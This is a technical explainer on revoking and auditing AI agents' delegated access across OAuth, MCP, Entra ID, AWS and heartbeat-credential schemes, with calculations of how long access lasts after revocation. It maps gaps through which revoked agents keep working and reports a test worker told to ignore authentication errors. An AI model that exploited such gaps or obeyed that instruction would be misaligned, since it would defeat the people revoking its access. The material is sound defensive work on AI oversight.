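# Revoking and auditing an AI agent's delegated access across cloud services and devices

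## How a person's access reaches an AI agent, and where its credentials are stored

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out in other systems. It might read a mailbox, edit a shared document, file an expense claim or change program code. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, limits the term to systems that act on what the model decides at run time, which excludes chatbots that only return text. To act in someone else's system, an agent needs credentials, which are tokens, keys or cookies that the system accepts as proof of permission.

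Some agents have their own account or directory entry, called an agent identity, and an administrator gives that identity its permissions directly. Others use access that belongs to a person, called the delegating user. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, treats it as normal for a single agent to have both kinds of access, and recommends that organisations keep the agent's own rights separate from those it exercises for someone else. Revoking access, which means withdrawing permission before it would have expired, is harder when the access belongs to a person, because she still uses it for her own work and copies of the credentials end up in places she never looks at.

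In most organisations the permission starts in a cloud directory, or identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID. This central service stores accounts and issues tokens for them.

### From consent to the first call

People once gave outside programs access to their accounts by sharing their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this. The program had to store the password, often in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth, the standard that replaced shared passwords with tokens, was therefore created partly to let owners revoke access one program at a time.

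OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is the person whose data the client wants to access, the client is the program that requests access, and the resource server holds the data. The authorisation server signs the person in and issues tokens. In a company, the cloud directory usually does this. An AI agent is a client, like any other program that requests access.

For agents, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. The protocol (MCP for short) is an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and its revision of July 2026 sets out these steps:

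1. The agent's client program calls a tool server without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a document that names its authorisation server. The refusal should also list the scopes the call needs, a scope being one specific permission such as reading files.
2. The client looks up the authorisation server and obtains an identifier for use there. The protocol now favours a method in which the client publishes a description of itself at a web address.
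3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. It sends along a value derived from the secret, and the address of the tool server for which it requests a token.
4. The user signs in and approves. Her password goes to the authorisation server and never to the agent.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with an authorisation code, a string that stands for the approval.
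6. The client trades the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who had intercepted the code alone would lack the secret. The authorisation server may add a refresh token, at its discretion.
7. The client repeats its first call, now with the access token attached. The tool server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this tool server and no other. Then it answers.

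An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a service accepts as proof of permission. Some tokens are only a reference that the service uses to look up the permission. Others contain the permission itself and a signature, so the service can check them without contacting the issuer, and revoking them may take longer to have an effect.

A refresh token lasts longer than an access token. When an access token expires, the service that holds the data returns an error, and the client sends the refresh token to the authorisation server to get a new access token and sometimes a new refresh token. The client never sends the refresh token to the service that holds the data. The user takes no part in this exchange, which is convenient but also means an agent can keep working long after she has forgotten that she approved it.

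A tool server may need to reach another system, such as a customer database. Model Context Protocol forbids the server to pass on the client's token, so it needs separate credentials for that system. South found in October 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardised this step and that developers often relied on custom solutions. The tool server's operator may therefore hold credentials for the user's data that neither the user nor her agent has ever handled.

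### What the directory, the application and the device keep

When a user consents to an agent's application in Entra ID, the directory normally does three things, according to Microsoft's *Grant consent on behalf of a single user by using PowerShell*. It adds an entry for the application if the organisation doesn't have one yet. For each programming interface (API) the application needs, it stores a grant, a lasting record of the permission that lets the application obtain tokens for the user's data. It also assigns the application to the user, so that it appears in a portal where she can review and revoke its access. Hardt's "authorization grant" is instead the temporary credential (such as the code in step 5) that a client exchanges for a token.

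According to Microsoft's documentation, the main fields of the stored grant identify the client application, the user, the API and the scopes, and an administrator can delete the grant. Another field records whether the grant covers a specific user or everyone in the organisation. If an administrator has consented for everyone, the user field is empty. There is then no separate record to delete for one employee, and deleting the shared grant withdraws the permission for all her colleagues too. Microsoft says the grant authorises the application to "impersonate" the user, and agent activity does tend to look like the user's own in the logs.

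Most browser-based applications do not use access and refresh tokens. Microsoft explains that a user who signs in to one through Entra ID receives two session tokens, one from the directory and one from the application. An application session is a login that the application issues and controls after the cloud directory has authenticated the user. The application applies its own access rules and might not send the user back to the directory while its session token is valid. An agent that operates a browser can work inside such a session without holding an OAuth token for the application.

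Which credentials are stored on a device depends on where the agent runs. A web application keeps its tokens on its own server, where the user can't reach them. An installed program keeps them on the user's machine, where the user can access them and, on some platforms, other programs may too. Hardt drew this distinction in 2012 for ordinary software, but many agents now run partly on a laptop and partly in a data centre. For such split programs, Hardt recommended registering each part as a separate client if the authorisation server had no better support for them. An administrator then has two registrations to find. A local credential cache is the set of tokens, keys or cookies that software stores on a device so that it doesn't have to ask for them again.

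Some credentials never pass through the consent procedure. An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to identify a calling program, and it often has no expiry date. Agents make heavy use of tools that run as small server programs on the same machine. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers that communicate over standard input and output should skip the OAuth steps and take their credentials "from the environment". In practice this often means a key that somebody pasted into a settings file. The cloud directory may hold no grant for that key, because nobody saw a consent screen. The Coalition for Secure AI would accept API keys only in older or low-risk settings, and only if they have narrow permissions and are replaced frequently.

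Directories, applications and tool servers can also keep audit logs, which record who did what and when. The Coalition recommends that every significant entry identify the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the resource, the permission used and a number that links related events across agents. But South reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own.

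### How agents differ from ordinary applications

Much of this applies equally to a calendar app or a backup program, but agents make the problem harder for several reasons, the simplest of which is speed. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. An agent can therefore do much more with a few minutes of leftover access than a person could.

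Agents also run unattended, sometimes hours or days after the instruction. A backup program does too, but it repeats the same task every night, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another company. Permission to read the records does not settle whether the assistant may send them to that service. The user approved a goal and a list of scopes before anyone, including the agent, knew which operations would follow.

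Sub-agents are probably the hardest part of revoking access. An agent can pass part of its task, and some of its access, to another agent, which may do the same. The sequence from the user to the last agent is called a delegation chain. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a delayed operation can outlast its approval. Even a single tool connection can involve several parties. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes arrangements that cross systems, services and organisational boundaries.

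OAuth is still useful for agents. South judges that existing methods work well when one agent uses tools inside one organisation and the user is present. Problems arise when agents work unattended or with outside providers, and many useful agents do both.

### Ana's agent at 14:00

Ana is a hypothetical employee whose agent runs partly on her laptop and partly in a cloud service. She has approved its access to her mail and files through her employer's cloud directory. At 14:00 an administrator revokes the agent's access in the directory. The table lists what exists at that moment. The access token's 75-minute lifetime is the average under Microsoft's default, which gives each token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes.

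| What exists at 14:00 | Who issued it | Where it is stored | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token, issued at 13:40 and valid for 75 minutes | The cloud directory | The running agent's memory | The services that receive it, by refusing it |
| Refresh token | The cloud directory | A file on the laptop | Ana or an administrator, in the cloud directory |
| Application session, 09:00 to 17:00 | An expense application | The application's servers, with a matching cookie in the agent's browser on the laptop | The expense application |
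| API key without expiry | The provider of a project-tracking tool | A tool configuration file on the laptop | Ana or the tool's administrator, at that provider |
| Sub-agent with part of Ana's access | Ana's agent, which passed the access on | Another provider's servers | That provider, or whoever issued the credential the sub-agent holds |
| Job scheduled for 18:00 | Ana's agent | The cloud service's scheduler | Ana or an administrator of the cloud service |

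The scheduled job is an instruction, not a credential, but it belongs in the table because it will start at 18:00 and use whatever credentials still work.

The administrator is working in the cloud directory, which issued only the two tokens. Microsoft acknowledges that Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session that an application issued. Nor can it revoke a key from a project-tracking company. Microsoft does offer an operation that invalidates a user's refresh tokens, but it covers every application the user has consented to, along with the session cookies in the user's browser. Using it to cut off one agent would force Ana to sign in again everywhere.

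The administrator now needs to know when the agent can no longer act and whether the records can show which actions Ana took and which the agent took.

The exposure window is the time from the decision to revoke access until the last moment a credential can still be accepted. Each row of the table has its own window, and the agent's access is not fully revoked until the longest one ends.

The other question is attribution, which means establishing from records which agent performed an action and for which person. Suppose a file disappears from Ana's folder at 14:20. Ana was at her desk and had permission to delete it, but her agent and the sub-agent may each still have held a working token. If the log gives only Ana's account name, any of the three could have deleted the file. Some tokens carry an actor claim, a field that names the party acting for the user, which could have let the log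 distinguish Ana from her agent. Without this or a similar marker, the administrator also cannot use the log to confirm that the revocation worked, because Ana's own activity after 14:00 looks the same as continued activity by her agent.

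## Why access continues after it has been revoked

When an administrator revokes an agent's permission in the cloud directory, the directory stops issuing tokens to the agent. But many services don't check with the directory when an agent calls them, so they continue to accept tokens it has already issued. An agent whose permission was revoked at 14:00 could therefore still open a user's mail at 14:01 with an access token issued at 13:40.

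### How a service checks a token

A self-contained access token is a short signed document containing a user identifier, the name of the service that may accept it, the scopes and an expiry time. The authorisation server signs it with a private key, and the service keeps a copy of the matching public key. When the agent calls, the service verifies the signature and checks that the token names that service, has not expired and has scopes that cover the request. Revoking access does not change the result of any of these checks, so the token keeps working until it expires. Many systems use these checks because they are fast and still work when the authorisation server is down.

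A service can instead use introspection, which means contacting the authorisation server that issued the token on every call. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defined the standard exchange. The service sends the token to the authorisation server and receives a record whose only mandatory field, "active", is true or false. Before returning "true", the authorisation server must check that the token hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it and that this service may accept it. A "false" response should contain nothing else, so the service can't distinguish an expired token from a revoked one. Introspection also works with self-contained tokens, since a service can verify the signature itself and still request the token's current state.

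If the mail service uses introspection to check the token on every call, the agent's first request after the 14:00 revocation fails. Each check adds a second request, so the introspection standard (Richer) allows services to cache the results to reduce the load. If the mail service caches results for five minutes and last checked at 13:58, it will accept the revoked token until 14:03. The standard forbids caching a result beyond the token's expiry and suggests that highly sensitive services not cache results at all.

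### What an OAuth revocation request cancels

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the standard request that a client sends to the authorisation server when it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has logged out or uninstalled the program. The server first checks that the token belongs to the client that sent the request. In Ana's case, that client is the agent the administrator wants to stop, so the administrator has to use the directory's own controls. The standard permits such controls but leaves each vendor to design them.

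The standard also requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those that came from the same grant. If a client revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token active, and the client can then use it to obtain another access token.

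Vendors handle token revocation differently. At Resend, an email-sending service, revoking a refresh token stops every access and refresh token under the same grant, according to its *Revoke Token* documentation. ezeep, a cloud printing company, can't revoke access tokens, which may stay valid for up to an hour. Its *Token Revocation* documentation instead forbids the client to keep using the token, but this rule can't be relied on to stop a misbehaving agent. Microsoft 365 has had a similar limitation. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), an instruction sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, states that administrators can revoke refresh tokens but not access tokens.

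Even where a server revokes access tokens, a service that checks only their signatures will continue to accept them. Lodderstedt and colleagues described three solutions. The service can look up each token with the issuer, the issuer can keep token lifetimes short, or the issuer and the service can exchange messages about revoked tokens, though no standard for doing so existed in 2013. Continuous access evaluation, in which the directory tells services to stop accepting a token before it expires, is a later example of the third method.

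A server's success reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that the revocation worked. The server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one, because an invalid token can't be used anyway. A script that sends the wrong string would report success while the real token stayed valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warned that a revocation may reach some of an issuer's servers later than others. The better test is to try the old token at the service and see whether the service refuses it.

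### Calculating the exposure window

For a self-contained token, the exposure window depends on four quantities. Let *s* be the time of issue, *L* the lifetime, *c* the tolerance that a service allows for differences between clocks, and *r* the time of the decision to revoke. Then

*W* = (*s* + *L* + *c*) − *r*

or zero if the result is negative. Ana's token dates from 13:40 and lasts 75 minutes, so without any clock tolerance it works until 14:55 and *W* is 55 minutes. A service that allows five minutes for clock differences would accept it until 15:00.

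The window is longest when the agent renews its token just before the decision, and it then equals the full lifetime *L* plus the tolerance. If the decision falls at a random moment and all tokens last equally long, the average is *L*/2. With Microsoft's random lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes, the average is about 38 minutes and the maximum is 90. The average is slightly more than half of 75 because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long-lived token than a short-lived one. Both CISA and Microsoft's instructions for revoking a user's access in an emergency give the default lifetime as one hour. An administrator who relies on that figure and concludes after 60 minutes that access has ended could be half an hour early.

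This calculation assumes that the refresh token has already been revoked. If the administrator overlooks it, the agent gets a new access token at 14:55, and the calculation has to start again from that time.

For an agent with several credentials, the window is the longest of the individual windows:

*W*(agent) = max(*W*₁, *W*₂, …, *W*ₙ)

After access is revoked in the directory, Ana's access token works for another 55 minutes, and her session in the expense application lasts another three hours, until 17:00. The key for the project-tracking tool has no expiry date, so the agent's total window of access has no upper limit. Someone could still cancel the key at 14:05, but revoking access in the directory doesn't cancel it, and halving the lifetime of the directory's tokens would not shorten the total window. An administrator who wants to shorten it has to start with the credential that lasts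 longest, which is often one the directory never issued.

An agent that makes four calls a second could make 13,200 of them in Ana's 55 minutes.

### The cost of shorter lifetimes

Where the directory's token is the longest-lived credential, shortening its lifetime reduces how long access can continue after revocation, but it increases the load on the authorisation server. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agents, each of which holds one access token and renews it on expiry. With 60-minute tokens, the server handles 10,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 2.8 renewals a second. With one-minute tokens, it handles 10,000 ÷ 60, or about 167 a second. If each agent uses five services and needs a separate token for each, the figure rises to about 833.

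Introspection involves a similar trade-off between server load and how quickly revocation takes effect. If each of the 10,000 agents calls a service once a second and the service checks every call with the authorisation server, that server receives 10,000 queries a second. If the service reuses each answer for a minute, the load falls to about 167 queries a second, but a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute, as with one-minute tokens.

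If 10,000 agents each renew their token every minute, the authorisation server receives about 167 requests a second. A modern server can handle that load, so the greater difficulty may be that every agent needs the server to respond every minute. If it is unreachable for two minutes, all the agents stop. With 60-minute tokens, the same outage would interrupt only the agents due for renewal, roughly one in thirty. But those tokens also let an agent keep working for up to an hour after the issuer has revoked its access. In any scheme that relies on renewal, changing the token lifetime changes both how long agents can work through an outage and how long they can keep access after revocation.

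### Stopping an agent in Microsoft Entra ID

Microsoft Entra ID has specific kinds of directory entry for agents, and an administrator needs to know which one to disable. The topmost is the agent identity blueprint, a template from which an organisation creates one or more agent identities. The blueprint holds the credentials for all of these identities, which have no password, key or certificate of their own and get their tokens through it. When an organisation adds a blueprint to its tenant (its own separate part of Entra ID), Microsoft creates another entry, the blueprint principal, which records that the blueprint is there and lets it obtain tokens.

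Some systems only admit users, so an agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams channel can have an agent's user account, an optional account that resembles a person's. Microsoft permanently pairs each of these accounts with a single agent identity. The account belongs to the agent and is separate from the account of a delegating user such as Ana. When an agent works for Ana, Microsoft issues a token with her as the subject and the agent identity as the actor.

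An administrator can disable a single agent identity or a blueprint, which affects every agent identity created from it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes disabling as a way to stop an identity from authenticating and receiving tokens while keeping its directory entry for investigation. Some blueprints serve several organisations, and disabling one globally can break agents in other tenants, according to a warning recorded in entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. The same site reports that a sponsor, the person who answers for an agent on the business side, can disable the agent but can't re-enable it. This division seems sensible because it lets someone without technical rights stop an agent quickly.

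The other approach covers the whole tenant. Conditional Access, part of Entra ID, uses rules set by administrators to decide whether to issue a token. Microsoft offers three policies for blocking agents. One blocks agent identities that act as themselves, another blocks agents' user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on those people's behalf.

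Administrators can easily pick the wrong policy. According to entradiff, Microsoft's documentation now makes clear that a policy aimed at agent identities does not cover an agent that acts on behalf of a user, because the user is the subject of that token. An administrator who blocks "all agent identities" at 14:00 may therefore leave Ana's agent able to obtain new tokens. The agent policies also don't cover ordinary applications, and agents made in earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, may be registered as such. Microsoft began migrating these agents automatically in September 2026.

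Microsoft recommends running the policies first in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. That is good advice for a planned change, but in an emergency it delays the block. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to build agents with generic application accounts, which are harder to recognise as agents.

All of these controls take effect when an agent next requests a token. According to the documentation, disabling a blueprint prevents its agents from authenticating or obtaining tokens from then on. This is more limited than a Microsoft blog post's claim that it "instantly shuts down all associated agents". An agent whose access token has 50 minutes left can keep using it for that time at any service that checks tokens by itself, unless the service takes part in continuous access evaluation. The table compares the controls on this basis.

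| Action in Entra ID | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Access tokens it already holds |
| Disable a blueprint | New tokens for all agent identities created from it | Access tokens those agents already hold |
| Block all agent identities | New tokens for agents that act as themselves | Agents that act on behalf of a person |
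| Block agents' user accounts | New tokens for agents that act through such an account | Agents that act as themselves or for a person |
| Block users from signing in to agents | New tokens for agents that act on behalf of people | Agents that act as themselves |
| Revoke a person's sessions | New tokens from any of her existing refresh tokens | Access tokens already issued, and sessions issued by applications |

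The name of the control in the last row, "Revoke sessions", is misleading because an administrator could easily take it to mean that every session has ended. Microsoft revised its emergency instructions in June 2026 to include this button, which is in the administration website, and describes the steps in those instructions as blocking new sign-ins and revoking refresh tokens.

When an administrator deletes a blueprint, Microsoft moves it to a recycle bin at once, but the background task that deletes its agent identities may run hours or days later. Until then, the agents still appear in the directory, though they should be unable to get new tokens because the blueprint holds their credentials. If the administrator restores the blueprint principal before the task runs, the agent identities are unaffected. After the task runs, she also has to restore each agent identity separately, and after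 30 days the deletion is permanent. In an urgent case, it is better to disable the blueprint first and delete it after the investigation.

Microsoft also has a policy in preview for forgotten agents. According to entradiff's summary, it notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy will eventually remove abandoned identities, but it will not catch an unwanted agent that runs every night, because that agent is never inactive.

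### Sessions and connections that outlast the directory account

Ana's expense application checked with Entra ID once, at 09:00, and has relied on its own session cookie since then. Entra ID can't revoke that session directly, so it will last until 17:00 unless somebody ends it sooner in the expense application.

Organisations can use provisioning to copy account changes from the directory to applications. Microsoft says this typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. If an administrator disables Ana's account at 14:00, the change might reach the application at 14:40, and the application can then end her sessions if its owner has configured it to do so. That helps when an employee leaves, but here the administrator wants to stop an agent while Ana keeps working. Her account remains enabled, so provisioning has no change to copy, and the expense application still treats the agent's session as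 a current employee's valid session. To end it, somebody has to log Ana out of that application, including in the browser she uses herself.

OAuth connections can outlast the account in the same way if the application issues its own tokens. Elastic, which sells search and data-analysis software, lets outside AI applications connect to its tools through the Model Context Protocol. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* warns that removing a user from the identity provider does not automatically revoke that user's connections, and tells administrators to revoke them by hand when someone leaves. An employee's agent might therefore keep its access to company data after her account is removed.

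Elastic lets an administrator revoke one user's connection or a whole client with all its connections. If only the connection is revoked, the user can reconnect by approving access again, so Ana could undo the revocation in a minute if nobody had told her the reason for it. If the client is revoked, nobody can use it any more, and its existing tokens stop working "at the next validation". Elastic also calls this termination immediate, which is true only if tokens are validated on every call or nearly every call. An administrator can test this by making a call with a token issued before the revocation.

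### How AWS refuses sessions it has already issued

Amazon Web Services (AWS) can do something that the Entra controls in the table can't. Programs on AWS often work under a role, a set of permissions that a user or program takes on for a limited time with temporary credentials. According to AWS, a role session lasts one hour by default, and an administrator can extend the limit to 12 hours. If AWS checked only the expiry time, revoked access could continue until the session ended.

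In AWS, access through temporary credentials does not continue after an administrator revokes it, because AWS evaluates the permissions behind the credentials each time somebody uses them (*Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*). An administrator can therefore change what an existing session may do. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a control that relies on this. When the administrator opens the role and chooses "Revoke active sessions", AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to sessions whose credentials were issued before a given moment. AWS supplies the time of issue with each request made with temporary credentials, so it can compare the two times and refuse old sessions.

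AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future because the new policy takes time to spread through its systems, and an agent that renewed its session during those seconds would otherwise keep its access. AWS says elsewhere in its documentation that policy changes may not take effect for a few minutes. If Ana's agent had started a 12-hour AWS session at 13:40, this control would cut its remaining access from 11 hours and 40 minutes to perhaps a few minutes.

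The AWS control cancels existing sessions but permits new ones, which is the opposite of Entra's gap. An agent that can still assume the role a minute later gets a new session to which the policy doesn't apply, so the administrator must also remove whatever lets the agent assume the role. The policy also doesn't affect long-term access keys, because it relies on an issue time that AWS doesn't supply for them.

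Revoking a role's active sessions in AWS affects everyone who uses the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. A more precise method is to deny access to a single source identity, a label that can record who was behind a session. The label can't be changed once it is set, and AWS keeps it when one role is used to assume another. An organisation that labels each agent's sessions separately could therefore stop one agent without stopping the others. However, the label must be set when the session begins, so an administrator can't add it to a session that is already running.

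Removing a role's permissions may leave some access in place, because storage buckets and some other resources have their own policies. AWS cautions that such a policy can still grant access to a user or role after an administrator removes its general permissions, unless an explicit denial applies.

AWS can do all this because it both issues the credentials and runs the services that accept them. A directory whose tokens go to hundreds of independent companies cannot control how those companies handle each call.

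### Credentials that need a heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a scheme, HBHC, that achieves short windows without any connection to the issuer. It is designed for agents that start other agents. A parent agent regularly produces a small signed message called a heartbeat, and each child agent must present a recent one along with its own credential. When an operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the children's credentials soon become useless, without anyone having to send a revocation message.

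Time is divided into numbered intervals, ten seconds long by default. In each interval, the parent signs the current number with a private key reserved for heartbeats and sends this heartbeat to its children. When a child calls a service, the service issues a random challenge, and the child signs it together with the latest heartbeat. The service, which already has the parent's public key, checks both signatures, confirms that the child's credential belongs to this parent, and compares the number in the heartbeat with its own clock. By default, it accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old.

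The longest window follows from this. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at the very start of interval 100 and the operator stops it a moment later. Services will accept that heartbeat through intervals 100, 101, 102 and 103, which is 40 seconds. In the paper's notation,

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the permitted age (30 seconds), Δ*h* is the length of an interval (10 seconds) and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's.

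With ten-second intervals, the longest window Deochake measured was 39.2 seconds, just under the formula's limit of 40. With two-second intervals, it was 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8. One test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, although Deochake counts it as passed. The excess is small and may come from how the test was timed, but the result falls slightly short of the guarantee the paper claims.

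Deochake also tested the scheme with real agents, using five workers based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After he stopped their parent, workers with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before counting stopped. Under HBHC, with settings that allowed at most 20 seconds of continued access, the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a separate test, a worker that received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying to make calls, but all ten failed.

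Both groups of workers made about four calls a second. At the recommended settings, they could keep making calls for up to 40 seconds after the shutdown, or about 160 calls. That is nearly as many as the 175 the paper cites as a weakness of OAuth. The main advantage is that the calls then stop, whereas an hour at the same rate would allow about 14,000. For an agent that can transfer money or delete records, 160 calls may already be too many.

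The paper's headline figure, a 90-fold reduction over OAuth, is 3,600 seconds divided by 40, so it holds only against one-hour tokens that services don't check with the issuer. A service that used introspection on every call and cached no answers would refuse the next call after revocation. It would therefore do better than HBHC while the network works, but HBHC has the advantage when a service can't reach the issuer.

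The heartbeat scheme also rests on several assumptions. The parent's heartbeat key must stay secret, because an attacker who steals it can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and services then need a message over the network to reject the key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware. The service must have the parent's public key before the connection fails. Its clock must also be accurate, because one that runs 30 seconds slow extends the window to 70 seconds. Finally, somebody has to notice a misbehaving parent and stop it, because it will otherwise keep producing heartbeats.

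Adoption is probably the larger obstacle, because every service that an agent calls, including the mail provider and the expense application, would have to add the heartbeat check. Deochake tested the scheme on a single workstation, partly with simulated network delays. It would change little for Ana today, because her project-tracking key would work without a heartbeat until its provider required one.

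The main objection is that the scheme can't distinguish a parent that an operator has stopped from one whose messages have been lost. A legitimate group of agents therefore freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which Deochake himself calls unacceptable for critical work. Agents that stop halfway through a payroll run or a database migration can also do damage. Deochake argues that refusal is still the right default where a rogue agent could cause irreversible harm. Occasional losses have little effect. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts, but a long outage of the parent would still freeze the group.

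Besides sending heartbeats over several routes, Deochake offers two ways to survive longer outages. The parent can sign heartbeats for future intervals in advance, or services can allow a grace period. He argues that signing in advance does not reduce safety, because an operator can replace the heartbeat key. But services must then receive the new key over the network, which the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. A grace period of six extra intervals would let agents keep their access through 100 seconds without a heartbeat, even if an operator had deliberately stopped their parent.

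## Telling services to reject a token before it expires

With continuous access evaluation, services keep accepting a token until the cloud directory sends a message telling them to stop, which is the opposite of how Deochake's heartbeats work. An outage therefore doesn't cut off legitimate agents, but if a message is lost, a revoked agent keeps its access.

Microsoft adopted this approach after finding in experiments that shorter token lifetimes made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. Entra ID doesn't offer introspection because Microsoft considers an extra request for every call too much overhead, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a study by the German security company ERNW.

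### From the revocation to the refusal

Suppose Ana's agent reads her mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, and the agent's software supports the scheme. Exchange has subscribed to certain events in Entra ID. The exchange that Microsoft documents would then run as follows:

1. The agent's software requests an access token from Entra ID. The request includes a marker declaring that the software can handle an early refusal.
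2. Entra ID issues the token, which may be valid for up to 28 hours, and the software stores it.
3. At 14:00 the administrator revokes all of Ana's refresh tokens, and Entra ID sends Exchange a revocation event about her.
4. The agent presents its stored token. The signature and expiry time are still good, but Exchange also checks for events about Ana and finds the revocation.
5. Exchange refuses the call and returns a "claim challenge", which tells the software to stop using the stored token and request a new one.
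6. The software sends the challenge and its refresh token to Entra ID, which checks its access policies again and, in this case, requires Ana to sign in.

An unattended agent stops at step 6 because nobody answers the prompt. But if Ana is at her desk, she may sign in out of habit and restart the agent, so the administrator should also remove the agent's grant and tell Ana why.

Entra ID sends these events when somebody deletes or disables an account, changes its password, turns on multifactor authentication for it or revokes all its refresh tokens. It also sends one when Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk. The list contains no event for deleting a single application's grant, so an administrator cutting off an agent has to choose between a signal that signs Ana out everywhere and a narrower change that may send no signal. Briefly disabling her account isn't a good compromise,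 because Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise an account that an administrator has enabled again.

Changes to Conditional Access policies or group membership take even longer. Microsoft says they can take up to a day to reach services, although it has cut the delay for some policy updates to two hours. An agent that already holds a long-lived token may therefore be able to keep using it for hours after a new policy blocks agents. For immediate effect, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions.

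### Standards for sending the signals

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events from one system to another. The sender and receiver use it to agree on the types of event, the subjects they concern and the method of delivery (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The sender transmits each event as a "security event token", a signed message that, unlike an access token, does not grant access. The sender can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for them.

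The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves, such as "session revoked". *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes the events as a way for receivers to reduce the access of "human or robotic users", so the standard could apply to agents. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final versions of both specifications in September 2025.

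Microsoft's scheme builds on CAEP, but ERNW found no public interface through which another company's service could take part. The only route is Global Secure Access, a Microsoft network product that protects the token a user needs to reach the network and so indirectly protects the services behind it. The developer of Ana's expense application could build a perfect CAEP receiver and still get no signal from Entra ID through Microsoft's scheme. A further profile, meant to make different vendors' products work together, isn't final because the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

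For applications that issue their own tokens, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes that an identity provider or security tool send a revocation request directly to the application's authorisation server, identifying a user. The server would have to revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make her sign in again before issuing new ones. It should also invalidate her access tokens, but may report success without doing so, because self-contained tokens sometimes can't be invalidated.

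The server's success code means only that it has accepted the request and begun. Parecki added an option for the server to send the caller a CAEP "session revoked" event once it has finished. The request would help when employees leave, since their connections to products such as Elastic's currently have to be revoked manually. It can't be used to stop just one agent, because it identifies a person and has no field for a client. Anyone who stole the caller's credentials could also log out large numbers of users, so Parecki recommends signed requests that expire after five minutes.

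Applications won't be able to rely on the proposal soon. Parecki's draft expired at the end of August 2026 and never had formal standing at the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards.

### Which services and clients take part

Microsoft's main documentation on continuous access evaluation concentrates on Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams. For enforcing access policies, it also includes Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft has since extended continuous access evaluation to Azure DevOps, its service for software development, and in August 2026 to Power Platform, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*.

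ERNW measured coverage by requesting tokens for several hundred Microsoft services and looking for the marker that shows support. Of the 740 tokens its testers could read, 33 (about 4.5%) had the marker. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and Azure Storage showed no sign of support. The percentage counts all services equally, so it probably understates the share of everyday work that the scheme covers, since mail, files and chat are among the 33. But an agent that manages cloud servers could spend a full day using none of the covered services.

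A service that supports the scheme can reject a token early in response to a signal only if the client requested a token that allows it, and the client chooses on each request. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens for services that support the scheme. An agent's developer can do the same, deliberately or by leaving out one line of code. A thief with a stolen refresh token can too, and would get an access token that lasts 60 to 90 minutes and that the scheme can't revoke. The scheme doesn't cover guest accounts, so signals might not cut off an agent that works for an outside contractor, even in Exchange.

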